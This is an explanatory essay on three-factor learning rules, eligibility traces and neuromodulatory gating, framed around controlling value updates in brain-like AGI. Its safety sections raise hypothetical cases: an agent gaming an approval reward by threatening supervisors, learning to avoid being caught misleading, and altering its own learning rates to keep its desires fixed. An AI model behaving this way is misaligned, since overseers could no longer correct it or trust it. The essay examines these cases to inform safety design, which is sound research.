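# Neuromodulatory gating of plasticity and three-factor learning rules as designs for controlling value updates in brain-like AGI

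## Why would anyone want to control when an AGI's values are updated?

Brains learn by changing the strength of the connections between nerve cells. Whether a connection changes depends partly on the activity of the two cells it joins and partly on chemicals such as dopamine, acetylcholine and noradrenaline, which reach many connections at once and can permit learning or hold it back. Neuroscientists call this "gating" and describe it with three-factor learning rules, in which the first two factors are the activity of each cell and the third is a signal from outside them. Engineers have built similar gates into artificial neural networks.

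Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and brain-like AGI would learn by algorithms similar to the brain's. It would keep learning what to want for as long as it ran. For safety, its designers might wish to choose which experiences can change what it wants, and a gate modelled on the one in the brain is a possible way to do that. No one has tested this on a brain-like AGI because none has been built.

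### Neurons, weights and rewards

Suppose a woman moves to a street with a bakery. A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other cells. Some neurons in her brain fire when she smells bread, and others fire when she turns towards the shop door. Neurons meet at synapses, where the sending (presynaptic) neuron influences the receiving (postsynaptic) one. The synaptic weight is the strength of that influence, which here means how strongly the smell prompts her to turn towards the door. In an artificial network, the equivalent is a number that scales one unit's effect on the next.

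The smell does little in the first week, but after a month it is enough on its own to make her turn, because the synaptic weights along the pathway have changed. Plasticity is change in synaptic weights caused by activity. The review *How TRPC Channels Modulate Hippocampal Function* reports that short-term plasticity lasts from milliseconds to several minutes, and long-term plasticity lasts hours, days or more. Lasting strengthening is called long-term potentiation (LTP), and lasting weakening is called long-term depression (LTD).

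In the classic account of plasticity, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, changes to a synapse depend only on the joint activity of the two neurons it connects. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, point out that a purely Hebbian rule takes no account of whether a change is useful. People watching a motorway do not remember every car, only unusual ones, such as a car in an accident. A child struggling to open a bottle remembers the attempt that worked. If every joint activation changed the synapse, new memories would soon overwrite old ones, so the brain needs a way to select which moments to learn from.

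Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the way many neurons respond and learn, are the brain's most likely means of controlling when it learns. If a van nearly hits a woman on a street corner, a burst of noradrenaline may help her remember that corner. *Neuromodulation of hippocampal long-term synaptic plasticity* (Palacios-Filardo and Mellor, 2019) reports that acetylcholine, noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin all facilitate lasting plasticity.

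*Exploring Neuromodulation for Dynamic Learning* summarises a well-known hypothesis by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya that gives each chemical one role: dopamine for learning from reward, serotonin for the balance between near and distant rewards, noradrenaline for the balance between exploring and getting on with a task, and acetylcholine for memory storage. Frémaux and Gerstner warn that the mapping need not be one-to-one, since a single dopamine signal could carry a mixture of reward and novelty. An engineer borrowing from the brain therefore has to copy a particular function rather than "the dopamine part".

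The learning rate is how much one experience changes the weights. A new customer who buys a stale loaf may stop going to the shop, while a customer of twenty years comes back anyway. If the learning rate is zero, the experience doesn't change the weights.

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A reward is a signal that scores what is happening as good or bad, such as the taste of warm bread to someone hungry. The value function is the learned part of the agent that scores situations or plans by how much reward it predicts they will bring. It makes the bakery seem a better idea than the supermarket before the woman has eaten anything. A value update is a change to the weights of the value function.

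In the standard theory, the reward prediction error drives these updates. It is the reward received plus the reward newly expected, minus the reward that had been expected. If she expected a decent loaf and bites into a superb one, the error is positive and the bakery's value goes up. By the tenth superb loaf she expects it, so the error is zero and she learns nothing more. The "newly expected" part covers good news that arrives before the reward, such as smelling bread from round the corner on a day when she thought the shop was shut. Dopamine neurons follow much the same pattern. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that their activity rises when a reward is better than predicted, does not respond to a fully predicted reward and dips when the reward is worse.

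### A subsystem that learns and a subsystem that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, combines these pieces into a picture of the whole brain in *Two subsystems*, the third post in his online series on the safety of brain-like AGI, which he last revised in January 2026. In his account, more than 90% of the human brain by volume is a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem, which holds instincts specified by the genome and, among other tasks, sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

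This division would explain how similar learning machinery produces such different animals. A human brainstem might send a reward for gaining social status, while a squirrel's might send one for burying nuts in autumn, so their broadly similar cortices would learn very different behavior. Byrnes compares this to a single machine-learning algorithm that becomes good at chess or Go depending on the reward and data that programmers supply.

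The Steering Subsystem has its own crude senses. For example, a mouse runs when a dark blob expands overhead, because the blob is often a bird. Byrnes argues that the genome cannot attach this reflex to the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns from scratch and nothing determines in advance which of its neurons will represent blobs. For the same reason, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to ideas such as debt or popularity. Innate rewards start from simple cues, and learning has to extend them to everything else a person cares about.

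The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its Steering Subsystem and could put anything in it. Byrnes expects that by default they would write drives unlike those of any animal, perhaps a drive to increase a company's bank balance. A drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants sounds much better, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one.

All this is one researcher's synthesis. It resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, which stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one, but Byrnes holds that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems. A sympathetic essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk still describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". The essay cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the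 hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution built special-purpose instincts into those regions. It is weaker evidence that they steer learning elsewhere in the brain, because a region could need many cell types for reflexes and hormones without sending elaborate training signals.

Today's leading AI systems are not of this kind either. They are large language models, which developers first train to predict huge quantities of mostly human text and then refine, partly by reinforcement learning. The Asterisk essay notes that no current AI learns fully continuously, as a brain does. Its author concedes that if language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes bets that they will not be enough. The case for gating an AGI's values depends on that bet, though the neuroscience of gating does not.

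### Too much sculpting, or too little

The motive for a gate comes from Byrnes's August 2025 post, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He thinks two learning algorithms run side by side in every brain. One learns how the world is. For example, someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact, but her desires don't change. The other learns what to want. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again. In reinforcement learning terms, the second algorithm makes value updates, which Byrnes calls "sculpting" desires.

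Sculpting brings the agent's desires ever closer to its reward function, which is a problem if that function differs from what the designers meant. For example, if the function rewards approval from human supervisors, an agent that models the world well enough may find that it can obtain approval by threatening them. Researchers call this specification gaming, or satisfying a reward function as written while defeating its purpose. Byrnes argues that this can happen without any malfunction, because an algorithm that fits desires more closely to the reward function also fits them more closely to its flaws. He challenges readers to write down any reward function for "support human well-being" that an AI could not game.

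An obvious remedy is to stop updating the AGI's desires at some point, perhaps by setting their learning rate to zero. The AGI would still have to learn about the world, since it would accomplish little if it could not learn new facts. Byrnes concedes that stopping these updates might make the AGI less capable in some ways, because habits depend on them. In his view, foresight and planning do not, and designers could probably let useful habits form while keeping the desires behind them weak.

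A simple timer would not work, however. Machine-learning engineers often stop training early because a network tends to learn the simple, general pattern in its data before it starts to memorise noise. Early stopping would work on desires only if the intended desire were the simpler one, so that the agent learned it first, and Byrnes doubts that it is. For example, an agent might receive a penalty whenever somebody notices that it has misled them. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, but the second connects directly to the person's annoyance. Byrnes expects the agent to learn this bad version from the first update, in which case stopping early would not help.

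So the pause has to be selective, and Byrnes thinks human compassion offers an example. He hypothesises that the brain contains a learned detector for other people that updates only when innate cues, such as a face or a voice, indicate that somebody is there. At other times it still works, but its learning rate is zero. A person can then feel for an absent friend without gradually learning that absent friends are safe to cheat. One reader commented that fear of getting caught and dependence on other people explain more of human decency than Byrnes's account suggests. Byrnes largely agreed, and said he needed only proof that such kindness is possible.

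In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 post, he later wrote that he had overstated the link between pausing updates and being nice. In the compassion example, the niceness comes from a reward that depends on the right thing, namely the belief that the other party is well. Pausing by itself produces phobias and risk aversion. A gate might therefore protect a good desire that is already there, but it cannot create one.

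Stopping value updates partway has two dangers, and Byrnes treats path-dependence as the minor one. If the reward function finishes sculpting the agent's desires, outsiders can at least read that function and reason about what would score highly. If the sculpting stops early, the agent's desires depend on which experiences came first, and perhaps even on the network's random initialisation, so they are harder to predict.

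He worries more about concept extrapolation. Suppose the designers locate the concept "human flourishing" inside the AGI, attach a high value to it and then freeze that value. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and it keeps changing as the AGI learns about the world, even though the value stays fixed. Sooner or later the AGI considers a plan, made possible by a technology that does not yet exist, that fits half of the associations and violates the others. A person would think it over and consult her social instincts again, but an AGI without such instincts has nothing comparable to consult. It might decide more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones that have no value attached.

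People disagree about how bad that would be. Some of the people Byrnes has in mind expect human extinction, while others expect philosophical mistakes and a future somewhat worse than it could have been. He leans towards the pessimistic end but admits that he has no crisp argument for it. A commenter on the 2025 post objected that language models already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions absorbed from human writing. Byrnes replied that he attributes this to their imitating human data, which he does not expect brain-like AGI to rely on. Another commenter pointed out that "under" and "over" suggest a safe middle, but an agent can have both problems at once. This seems right, and it matters for design because a gate that closes halfway through training could preserve flaws the agent has already learned while its concepts still drift.

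Byrnes offers no solution. In the 2026 post, he restates the problem as a dilemma and finds both options intuitively unacceptable. If forced to choose, he says, he mostly favours continued updating, since people already live that way. So although he supplied the best-developed motive for gating value updates, he does not currently advocate simply shutting them off. That leaves the narrower idea of a gate that allows some value updates and blocks others.

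### Gates, teaching signals and four tests

Any such design has to distinguish two kinds of control over learning. A gate is a signal that sets whether or how fast learning happens, while a teaching signal sets its direction. Suppose the woman from the bakery has a heavy cold and the bread tastes of nothing. Her prediction error is negative, and without a gate it would lower the value she assigns to the bakery. A gate that closed during illness would prevent that update, even though the error would be just as large.

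Reward prediction error is the standard example of a teaching signal because it can push learned value up or down, as *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains. The novelty signal that Frémaux and Gerstner describe works as a gate. It signals when to store a memory, and the neurons active at that moment determine the memory's content. *The Role of Neuromodulators in Cortical Plasticity. A Computational Perspective* (Pedrosa and Clopath, 2017) also models neuromodulators as gating plasticity and controlling the learning rate.

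Brains do not always use separate signals to control when they learn and what they learn. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches its tutor's song. When the bird sings to a mate, according to the Asterisk essay, the same circuits suppress these error signals and the song doesn't change. Suppressing the error signals therefore has the same effect as closing a gate on plasticity.

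For an AGI, this distinction limits what gating can achieve. A gate blocks good updates along with bad ones when it is closed, and it does not correct a flawed reward function when it is open. Whether a gate is worth having therefore depends on four tests.

1. Does it act at the right time? Rewards usually arrive after the behaviour that earned them. A rat in a maze chooses a turning first and finds the food later, and a supervisor may discover a deception days after praising it. The gate has to govern the lesson from the original act, which is why the temporary marks that activity leaves at synapses matter so much to the theory.
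2. Does it act on the right synapses? The AGI has to go on learning about Kampala while its desires stay put. A chemical that washes over a whole brain region looks like a poor tool for that. In the network model of *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories*, feedback from the chosen action marks the synapses that may change, and a broadcast prediction error then sets the sign and size of the change, so a widespread signal can at least have selective effects.
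3. Is it under the control of the right signal? Something has to open and close the gate. If human approval opens it, an agent that can extort approval can open it too, and the flaw has only moved from the reward function to the gate. A signal that the agent cannot influence may in turn be too crude to tell a good lesson from a bad one.
4. Does it hold? A capable AGI might alter its own learning rates, or avoid every situation in which its desires could change. And even if the weights of the value function never move again, the concepts that feed into them can, so that the same frozen numbers come to favour different things.

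## How does a three-factor learning rule work?

Put a rat in a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of the left arm. At the junction, some neurons in its hippocampus fire because of where it is. If it turns left, other neurons, possibly in the striatum, fire because of what it is doing. Under a Hebbian rule, the synapses between these two groups change as follows:

rate of change of weight = joint activity of the two neurons

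The equation has no term for the cheese, so ten left turns that don't lead to it strengthen the synapses as much as ten that do. Since stronger synapses make the next left turn more likely, the rule can entrench a useless habit. Frémaux and Gerstner, who use this maze as their example, class Hebbian learning as "unsupervised", meaning that it adapts a network to recurring patterns in its input without any measure of success. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is more exact about timing but has the same limitation. In its usual form, a synapse strengthens if the presynaptic neuron fires a few milliseconds before the postsynaptic one and weakens if the order is reversed, whether or not the turn leads to cheese.

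For the cheese to influence learning, the rule needs a record of which synapses took part, because spikes last only milliseconds and the rat may take several seconds to reach the end of the arm.

### A fading trace and a third factor

Three-factor rules keep that record at the synapse itself. Joint activity leaves an eligibility trace, e, which fades. A third factor, M, converts whatever remains of the trace into a change in the weight, w:

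rate of change of e = joint activity − e/τ

rate of change of w = M × e

The time constant τ (tau) sets how slowly the trace fades. When M is zero, the weight does not change, however large the trace is. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe the trace as a flag that standard electrical recordings do not show directly, probably a short-lived state of the molecules inside the synapse. The trace is a candidate weight change that takes effect only if the third factor arrives before the trace fades.

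Suppose τ is 1 second and a burst of joint activity sets the trace to 1, after which both neurons fall silent. After t seconds the trace has shrunk to exp(−t/τ), so 37% of it remains after 1 second and 2% after 4 seconds. If the third factor, M, arrives as a brief pulse of size 0.5, it would therefore raise the weight by 0.5 immediately after the burst, by 0.18 after 1 second, or by 0.01 after 4 seconds.

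A trace must last until the reward arrives but fade fast enough to favor the action that led to it. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for her bottle three times and grasps it only on the third try. Suppose the attempts come three, two and one seconds before the milk. If the trace's time constant τ is 1 second, 5%, 14% and 37% of the traces remain when the milk arrives, so the successful attempt gets about two-thirds of the credit. If τ is 10 seconds, 74%, 82% and 90% remain, and the failed attempts get nearly as much credit as the successful one. If τ is a tenth of a second, almost nothing remains of any trace. The theory therefore requires traces that last about as long as an elementary action, roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds, though Gerstner and colleagues knew of no published measurement of such a trace from before 2015.

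M sets both the speed and the direction of learning, since a positive trace combined with a negative M weakens the synapse. Under STDP, the trace can be negative if the postsynaptic neuron fired first, and a negative M then strengthens the synapse. Because a chemical cannot have a negative concentration, M in the models usually stands for the deviation from a running average, but two chemicals could also represent positive and negative values separately. M is the same for every synapse it reaches, so in this simple version only the traces determine which synapses change.

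The third factor may also persist after the event that triggers it. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System*, a paper about a computer built to simulate networks of neurons, gives the equations of a well-known model by Eugene Izhikevich. In that model, each spike of a dopamine neuron adds a fixed amount to the dopamine concentration, which then decays with its own time constant, and the weight changes at a rate equal to the concentration times the trace. Synapses active shortly after a reward can therefore change too, because some dopamine is still present when their traces form. A gate that closes slowly would likewise allow learning from events that came after the one it opened for.

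Multiplying M by the trace is only the simplest choice. Frémaux and Gerstner's general formula does not specify how the three factors combine, because they judged the experimental data too scarce to determine this. In some preparations a neuromodulator changes the shape of the STDP curve as well as its height, which no single multiplier can reproduce.

### From noradrenaline to "three factors"

Gerstner and colleagues trace the idea to at least a 1968 paper by Crow. Crow, and then Kety in 1970, proposed that noradrenaline in the cortex provides the reinforcement that learning requires. In Kety's version, the arousal caused by a new stimulus would favour lasting strengthening of all the synapses active at that moment. His proposal already combines local activity with a widespread signal, but the two must coincide because nothing marks the active synapses for later strengthening.

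Later experiments weakened the case for noradrenaline. According to the review *Cortical noradrenaline attention and arousal*, early experiments that destroyed the locus coeruleus, the main source of the cortex's noradrenaline, supported Crow's proposal. Experimenters then used a toxin that removed cortical noradrenaline more thoroughly and selectively, and their rats still learned to press a lever for food and to avoid a taste that had made them ill. Crow's arrangement does not depend on noradrenaline, however, and theorists of reward learning have since given the role mostly to dopamine.

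The eligibility trace has a separate origin. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, a report for the United States Air Force, Klopf (1972) applied the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" to single neurons. Under this law, animals repeat whatever has brought them satisfaction. Klopf's report contains the earliest use of the term "eligibility" that Gerstner and colleagues list. They add that some of the early work left it unclear whether presynaptic activity alone could set a trace. This matters in the maze, where the neurons for "at the junction" connect to both "turn left" and "turn right". If their activity were enough, it would mark both sets of synapses, and the cheese would strengthen the synapses for the wrong turn as well as the right one.

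Andrew Barto investigated at the University of Massachusetts whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing. He required activity in both neurons. In 1985 he used the words "three factors", the earliest use Gerstner and colleagues know of. In the same line of research, his student Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, which supplies one of the most important candidates for M.

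### What the third factor can be

The two equations do not specify what M stands for. Frémaux and Gerstner list five possibilities, and the same equations produce a different kind of learning with each one.

| Third factor M | Kind of learning | Which activity gets strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus mean reward | Covariance rule | Activity that goes with better outcomes than usual |
| Temporal-difference error | Temporal-difference learning | Activity that comes before outcomes better than predicted |
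| Raw reward | Gated Hebbian learning | Whatever was active shortly before a reward |
| Surprise or novelty | Surprise-modulated learning | Whatever was active around an unexpected event |
| A positive constant | Ordinary Hebbian learning or STDP | Any activity that recurs together |

With a constant M, every trace becomes a weight change and the rat again learns useless turns. If M signals surprise, the rule is more selective. Frémaux and Gerstner imagine a network that has learned to recognise apples and then sees its first banana. The failure to recognise it triggers a novelty signal, and the neurons that the banana has activated strengthen their connections with one another. The apple neurons receive the same signal but do not change, because they are silent. This kind of learning hardly needs a long trace, because surprise can arrive together with the activity, but it stores bad events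 as readily as good ones.

Subtracting the mean reward from the reward gives a measure of success, and there are two main routes to learning rules that use it. One is reward-modulated STDP (R-STDP), which stores the result of the ordinary STDP rule in a trace and multiplies the trace by success. Its inventors arrived at it by plausible guesswork, but *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback* (Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass, 2008) gives conditions under which it achieves a desired effect. The paper's results imply that a neuron can use R-STDP to classify the timing of its inputs as well as their spatial pattern.

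The other route starts from the goal of increasing expected reward. Policy-gradient methods estimate how a small change in each weight would alter that reward, then move the weight in the direction that increases it. For neurons that fire partly at random, this calculation produces a three-factor rule called R-max. Its trace counts the coincidences between the two neurons and subtracts the number expected from the same input. If a neuron happens to fire an extra spike and the outcome is unusually good, R-max strengthens the synapses that helped to cause the spike. Both R-max and R-STDP are slow because they depend on chance variation and on averages over many trials, typically thousands according to Frémaux and Gerstner.

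Temporal-difference learning is faster because it uses predictions. Its error, δ, is the reward prediction error in a form that applies from one moment to the next:

δ = reward on the way to the next state + value of the next state − value of the present state

A "state" is a situation, such as standing at the junction. When the rat reaches a better state than it expected, δ is positive and the recently active synapses strengthen. Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2013) derived a version for spiking neurons in *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons*. It has a "critic", which learns the values, and an "actor", which learns what to do. A single trial typically moves the weights in the right direction, so a few trials may be enough. However, the network must already have a useful representation of its states, and standard reinforcement learning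 theory does not explain where that comes from.

Temporal-difference learning also stops on its own as the prediction becomes accurate. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, the rat first expects 0, and each visit corrects half of the error. The errors are then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the first four visits. As the prediction approaches 1, M approaches zero, and the traces left by the rat's behaviour fade without effect. If somebody removes the cheese, the error becomes negative and learning starts again.

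A value function trained this way keeps changing until it predicts the reward correctly, then settles without outside intervention. This is attractive for controlling value updates, but the function settles even if the reward function is a bad one. For example, an agent that has learned to extract approval by threats also has zero error if it predicts the approval accurately.

### Why opening a gate is not enough

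Surprise and raw reward act mainly as gates, and one can work out exactly what a gate does to the weights in the long run. Write H, for "Hebbian term", for the trace as it stands when M arrives. The weight change on one occasion is M × H. Now split each quantity into its mean and its deviation from the mean on that occasion, m or h:

M × H = (mean M + m) × (mean H + h)

= mean M × mean H + mean M × h + m × mean H + m × h

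Averaged over many occasions, the two middle terms vanish, because deviations from a mean average out to zero. The average of m × h is, by definition, the covariance of M and H. So:

average weight change = covariance of M and H + mean M × mean H

*Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner, 2010) reports this result. The covariance is positive if the third factor tends to be high when the trace is high, which is how the rule detects that a left turn goes with cheese. The product of the means does not depend on whether the two are correlated. It is a drift term, left over from unsupervised Hebbian learning.

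Suppose a gate is open (M = 1) at random half the time and shut (M = 0) otherwise, so the mean of M is 0.5. Suppose also that the mean of H is 0.2, because two neurons often happen to fire together, and that the covariance of M and H is 0, because their firing is unrelated to the gate. The weight still rises by an average of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per occasion, or 10 over a hundred occasions. It would have risen by 20 with the gate permanently open, so the gate halves the speed of the unwanted learning but doesn't change its direction.

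If the third factor is instead +1 after good outcomes and −1 after equally frequent bad ones, its mean is 0. If H is 0.3 before good outcomes and 0.1 before bad ones, its mean is still 0.2, but the drift is now 0 × 0.2 = 0. The covariance is half of 0.3 minus half of 0.1, which is 0.1. This weight also rises by 0.1 per occasion, so someone who looked only at the weights could not tell the two cases apart, but here it rises because the activity is correlated with success.

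The drift impairs learning in simulations. Frémaux and colleagues trained five model neurons to respond to a fixed input pattern with particular sequences of spikes, over 5,000 one-second trials. At the end of each trial, all the synapses received the same signal, based on the neurons' average score. R-STDP failed to learn when the mean of this signal differed from zero by about a quarter of its standard deviation. When the mean was sufficiently negative, the network performed worse than before training. The errors also fit the drift explanation. STDP by itself tends to make neurons fire earlier and earlier in response to a repeated input, and the neurons fired too early when the mean signal was positive and too late when it was negative. Lowering the learning rate did not help R-STDP, which suggests that noise was not the cause.

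R-max performed much better. Its trace subtracts the expected number of coincidences, so the mean of H is zero and the drift disappears whatever the mean of M. But because the rule has no Hebbian tendency, it cannot do unsupervised learning when that is needed.

R-STDP avoids the drift only if the mean of M is zero, and subtracting one overall average of past rewards doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a rat alternates between an easy maze with a mean reward of 0.8 and a hard one with a mean of 0.4. Its overall average is 0.6, so M averages +0.2 in the easy maze and −0.2 in the hard one, and the drift returns with opposite signs in the two mazes. In the simulations, R-STDP could not learn more than one pattern with a single running average, but it learned at least 32 with a critic that kept a separate average for each pattern.

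The critic has to learn those averages, but R-STDP cannot train it, because R-STDP works properly only once the averages are right. Temporal-difference learning can, because errors that do not yet average zero drive its learning. It is finished when the average error reaches zero, which is when R-STDP can begin learning undisturbed. Frémaux and colleagues found that practising one task at a time, in blocks of 500 trials, worked as well as having a critic, but an animal or an AGI can rarely separate its tasks this way.

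The drift caused by a Hebbian bias is sometimes useful. In *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space*, Vasilaki, Frémaux and colleagues (2009) simulated the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. Their model chose a direction of movement based on where a "bump" of activity formed in a ring of neurons. A pure policy-gradient rule failed the task, but a version with some Hebbian bias learned it within 20 trials, much as rats do. The bias helped because stronger activity made an action more likely, so strengthening whatever had been active before a reward favored the rewarded action.

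Izhikevich's model, which learns from raw reward, relies on a drift in the other direction. Its rewards are rare and always positive, and Izhikevich balanced the network so that H averages slightly below zero. All the synapses therefore tend to weaken, except the one whose activity triggers the reward. Both models work because their designers matched the bias to the task, which is harder for a system that must learn many things at once.

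A designer also can't assume that real neurons lack unsupervised learning. Kerr, Grayden and colleagues point out in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning* (2014) that earlier models made this assumption when simulating monkeys that learn to raise the firing rates of single neurons for reward. Frémaux and colleagues instead derive the testable prediction that, in areas that learn from reward, STDP should be absent when dopamine is at its baseline level. The evidence was unclear when Frémaux and Gerstner reviewed it. Synapses in slices of striatum did show STDP without added dopamine, but the slices probably already contained a little, and no one knew how much.

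### Keeping the gate and the error apart

None of the five entries in Frémaux and Gerstner's table has a gate and an error at the same time. A design for controlling value updates needs both, and the natural way to combine them is:

weight change = η × G × δ × e

Here η (eta) is the basic learning rate, and G is the gate, which ranges from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The error δ sets the direction of the change, and the trace e determines which synapses are eligible. With η at 0.1, the gate fully open, an error of −0.5 and a trace of 0.4, the weight falls by 0.02. With the gate half closed, it falls by 0.01, and with the gate shut, it doesn't change. The rule has partial precedents in neuroscience. For example, *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* multiplies a learning rate, functions of the dopamine level and separate traces for different orders of spikes. No one has tried the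 rule above on the values of a brain-like AGI.

The separate error removes the drift that a gate alone permits. The random gate from before is open half the time, and H again averages 0.2. If the errors average zero in each kind of situation and are independent of the gate, then G × δ also averages zero, and the drift is 0 × 0.2 = 0. With G alone, the drift is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In a value function, this drift would make the agent want things merely because they were often present when the gate was open.

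Adding the two signals together is no better. Suppose dopamine carries a mixture of reward and novelty, and a synapse responds only to the total. If the novelty part averages 0.5 and the error averages zero, M again has a mean of 0.5 and the weight again drifts by 0.1. The learning system would need to separate the parts before either reached the weights.

Multiplying the error by the gate signal in advance and broadcasting the product as a single M gives the same result at any one synapse, but a single M cannot block updates at only some synapses. Designers who wanted an AGI's habits to keep forming while its values stayed fixed, as Byrnes suggests might be possible, would need to send the same error through two different gates. Combining the signals also loses information. An M of zero could mean that the gate was shut, or that it was open and events turned out exactly as predicted, so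 it would not show whether the gate had worked.

Even a separate gate can affect what an agent learns to want if it opens more readily for one kind of error. For example, a customer might be learning the value of a bakery whose loaves are superb (worth 1) or poor (worth 0) equally often, so the correct value is 0.5. If the gate opens fully for pleasant surprises but only halfway for unpleasant ones, upward and downward changes balance only when the value reaches two-thirds. If it shuts completely for unpleasant surprises, the value climbs towards 1, and the customer comes to expect a superb loaf every time. This happens even though every error is correct and the gate doesn't set the direction of any update. A gate that depends on human approval could easily behave like this, because people tend to approve of good news.

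## Do real synapses keep eligibility traces, and for how long?

Theorists assumed for decades that synapses keep eligibility traces. Apart from one study in locusts that Gerstner and colleagues mention, the main evidence dates from 2014 or later and comes from the striatum, cortex and hippocampus. The traces last from about a second to a minute or more, and some do not behave as the basic equations predict.

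To show that a trace exists, an experimenter has to rule out simpler explanations. Pairing, which means making the two neurons fire close together, should change the weight little or not at all by itself, and the neuromodulator alone should not change it. When the neuromodulator arrives after the pairing, the weight should change, and the change should shrink as the delay grows. It also helps to test the reverse order, because if a modulator released just before the pairing worked equally well, leftover chemical could explain the result without a trace.

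Most of this work uses slices of mouse brain about 0.3 mm thick, which survive for hours in oxygenated salt solution. In a slice, the experimenter can control the input, the spikes and the neuromodulator separately.

### Dopamine in the striatum

Most synapses in the striatum sit on spines, tiny bulbs on a neuron's branches (its dendrites). Larger spines usually have stronger synapses. *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (Yagishita et al., 2014) reported that dopamine enlarged spines only if it arrived 0.3 to 2 seconds after the spines received input.

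Earlier experimenters struggled to test this because dopamine fibres run among the fibres that release glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, and an electrode stimulates both. Yagishita's doctoral thesis, which has the same title as the paper, describes how light was used to control the two separately. A laser released glutamate at a single spine, and 10 milliseconds later an injected current made the neuron fire three spikes. Ten of these pairings made a train lasting about a second, and each spine received 15 trains, one every 10 seconds. At a fixed time relative to each train, flashes of blue light made genetically modified dopamine fibres release a burst of dopamine lasting about 0.3 seconds.

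The dopamine burst had no significant effect if it began a second before the train or at the same time. The effect was largest when the burst began 0.6 seconds after the train started, and it disappeared by 5 seconds. Yagishita also measured the synapses electrically, with five or six cells at each delay, and found LTP at 0.6 seconds but not at 0 or 2 seconds.

These delays count from the start of a train that itself lasted a second. Gerstner and colleagues count from its end, so they place the peak 0.4 seconds before the pairing finished. The enlargement differed significantly from pairing without dopamine only at delays of 0.6 and 1 second, when the dopamine arrived during the train or just as it ended. At 2 seconds, after the synapse had been quiet for a second, the enlargement was not significant by itself. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that dopamine has to follow at least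 some of the activity, but weaker evidence that the synapse keeps a trace of that activity through a second of silence.

The thesis also explains why the order matters. Spikes let calcium into the neuron, and the calcium primes an enzyme that makes a messenger molecule, cyclic AMP, when dopamine arrives. Another enzyme breaks down cyclic AMP, especially fast in the thin outer branches where the spines are, so cyclic AMP builds up there only if calcium has primed the first enzyme before the dopamine arrives. The cyclic AMP then sets off a chain of reactions that frees CaMKII, an enzyme the spine needs to grow.

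When Yagishita blocked the destroying enzyme with a drug, papaverine, dopamine also enlarged spines at delays of 0 and 2 seconds. The window therefore results from two competing reactions, and changing one of them was enough to make the synapse respond to activity that would normally have no effect. The thesis compares this with the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which serotonin released by an unpleasant event strengthens a defensive reflex only if calcium has risen beforehand.

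Other laboratories found similar results. The thesis cites a 2015 study of the olfactory tubercle, a neighbouring region, in which dopamine enhanced plasticity only within a second of the input. *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, by Shindou, Shindou and colleagues, tested the idea of an eligibility trace with electrical recordings from the striatum of adult mice. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, include that study among the experiments in which a modulator applied seconds after pairing produced LTP.

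Yagishita studied only neurons with D1 receptors, which respond to a rise in dopamine. Neurons with D2 receptors may detect a fall, which happens when a reward is worse than expected. The experiment therefore doesn't cover worse-than-expected rewards, and the thesis leaves open whether neurons with D2 receptors have a time window of their own.

### Separate traces for strengthening and weakening in the cortex

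In the cortex, a synapse can apparently keep two kinds of trace. He, Huertas and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, recorded from neurons in slices of visual cortex while stimulating two separate sets of input fibres to each neuron. Input from one set arrived 10 milliseconds before the neuron fired a burst of four spikes, an order that normally favours strengthening. Input from the other set arrived 10 milliseconds after the burst, which normally favours weakening. Repeating these pairings 200 times over 20 seconds did not by itself change the synapses in either set.

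They then puffed a neuromodulator onto the slice for 10 seconds. Noradrenaline raised the response to the "input first" fibres to 132% of its original size, and serotonin lowered the response to the "spikes first" fibres to 73%. Neither changed the response to the other set of fibres, and neither had a lasting effect on synapses that had received no pairing.

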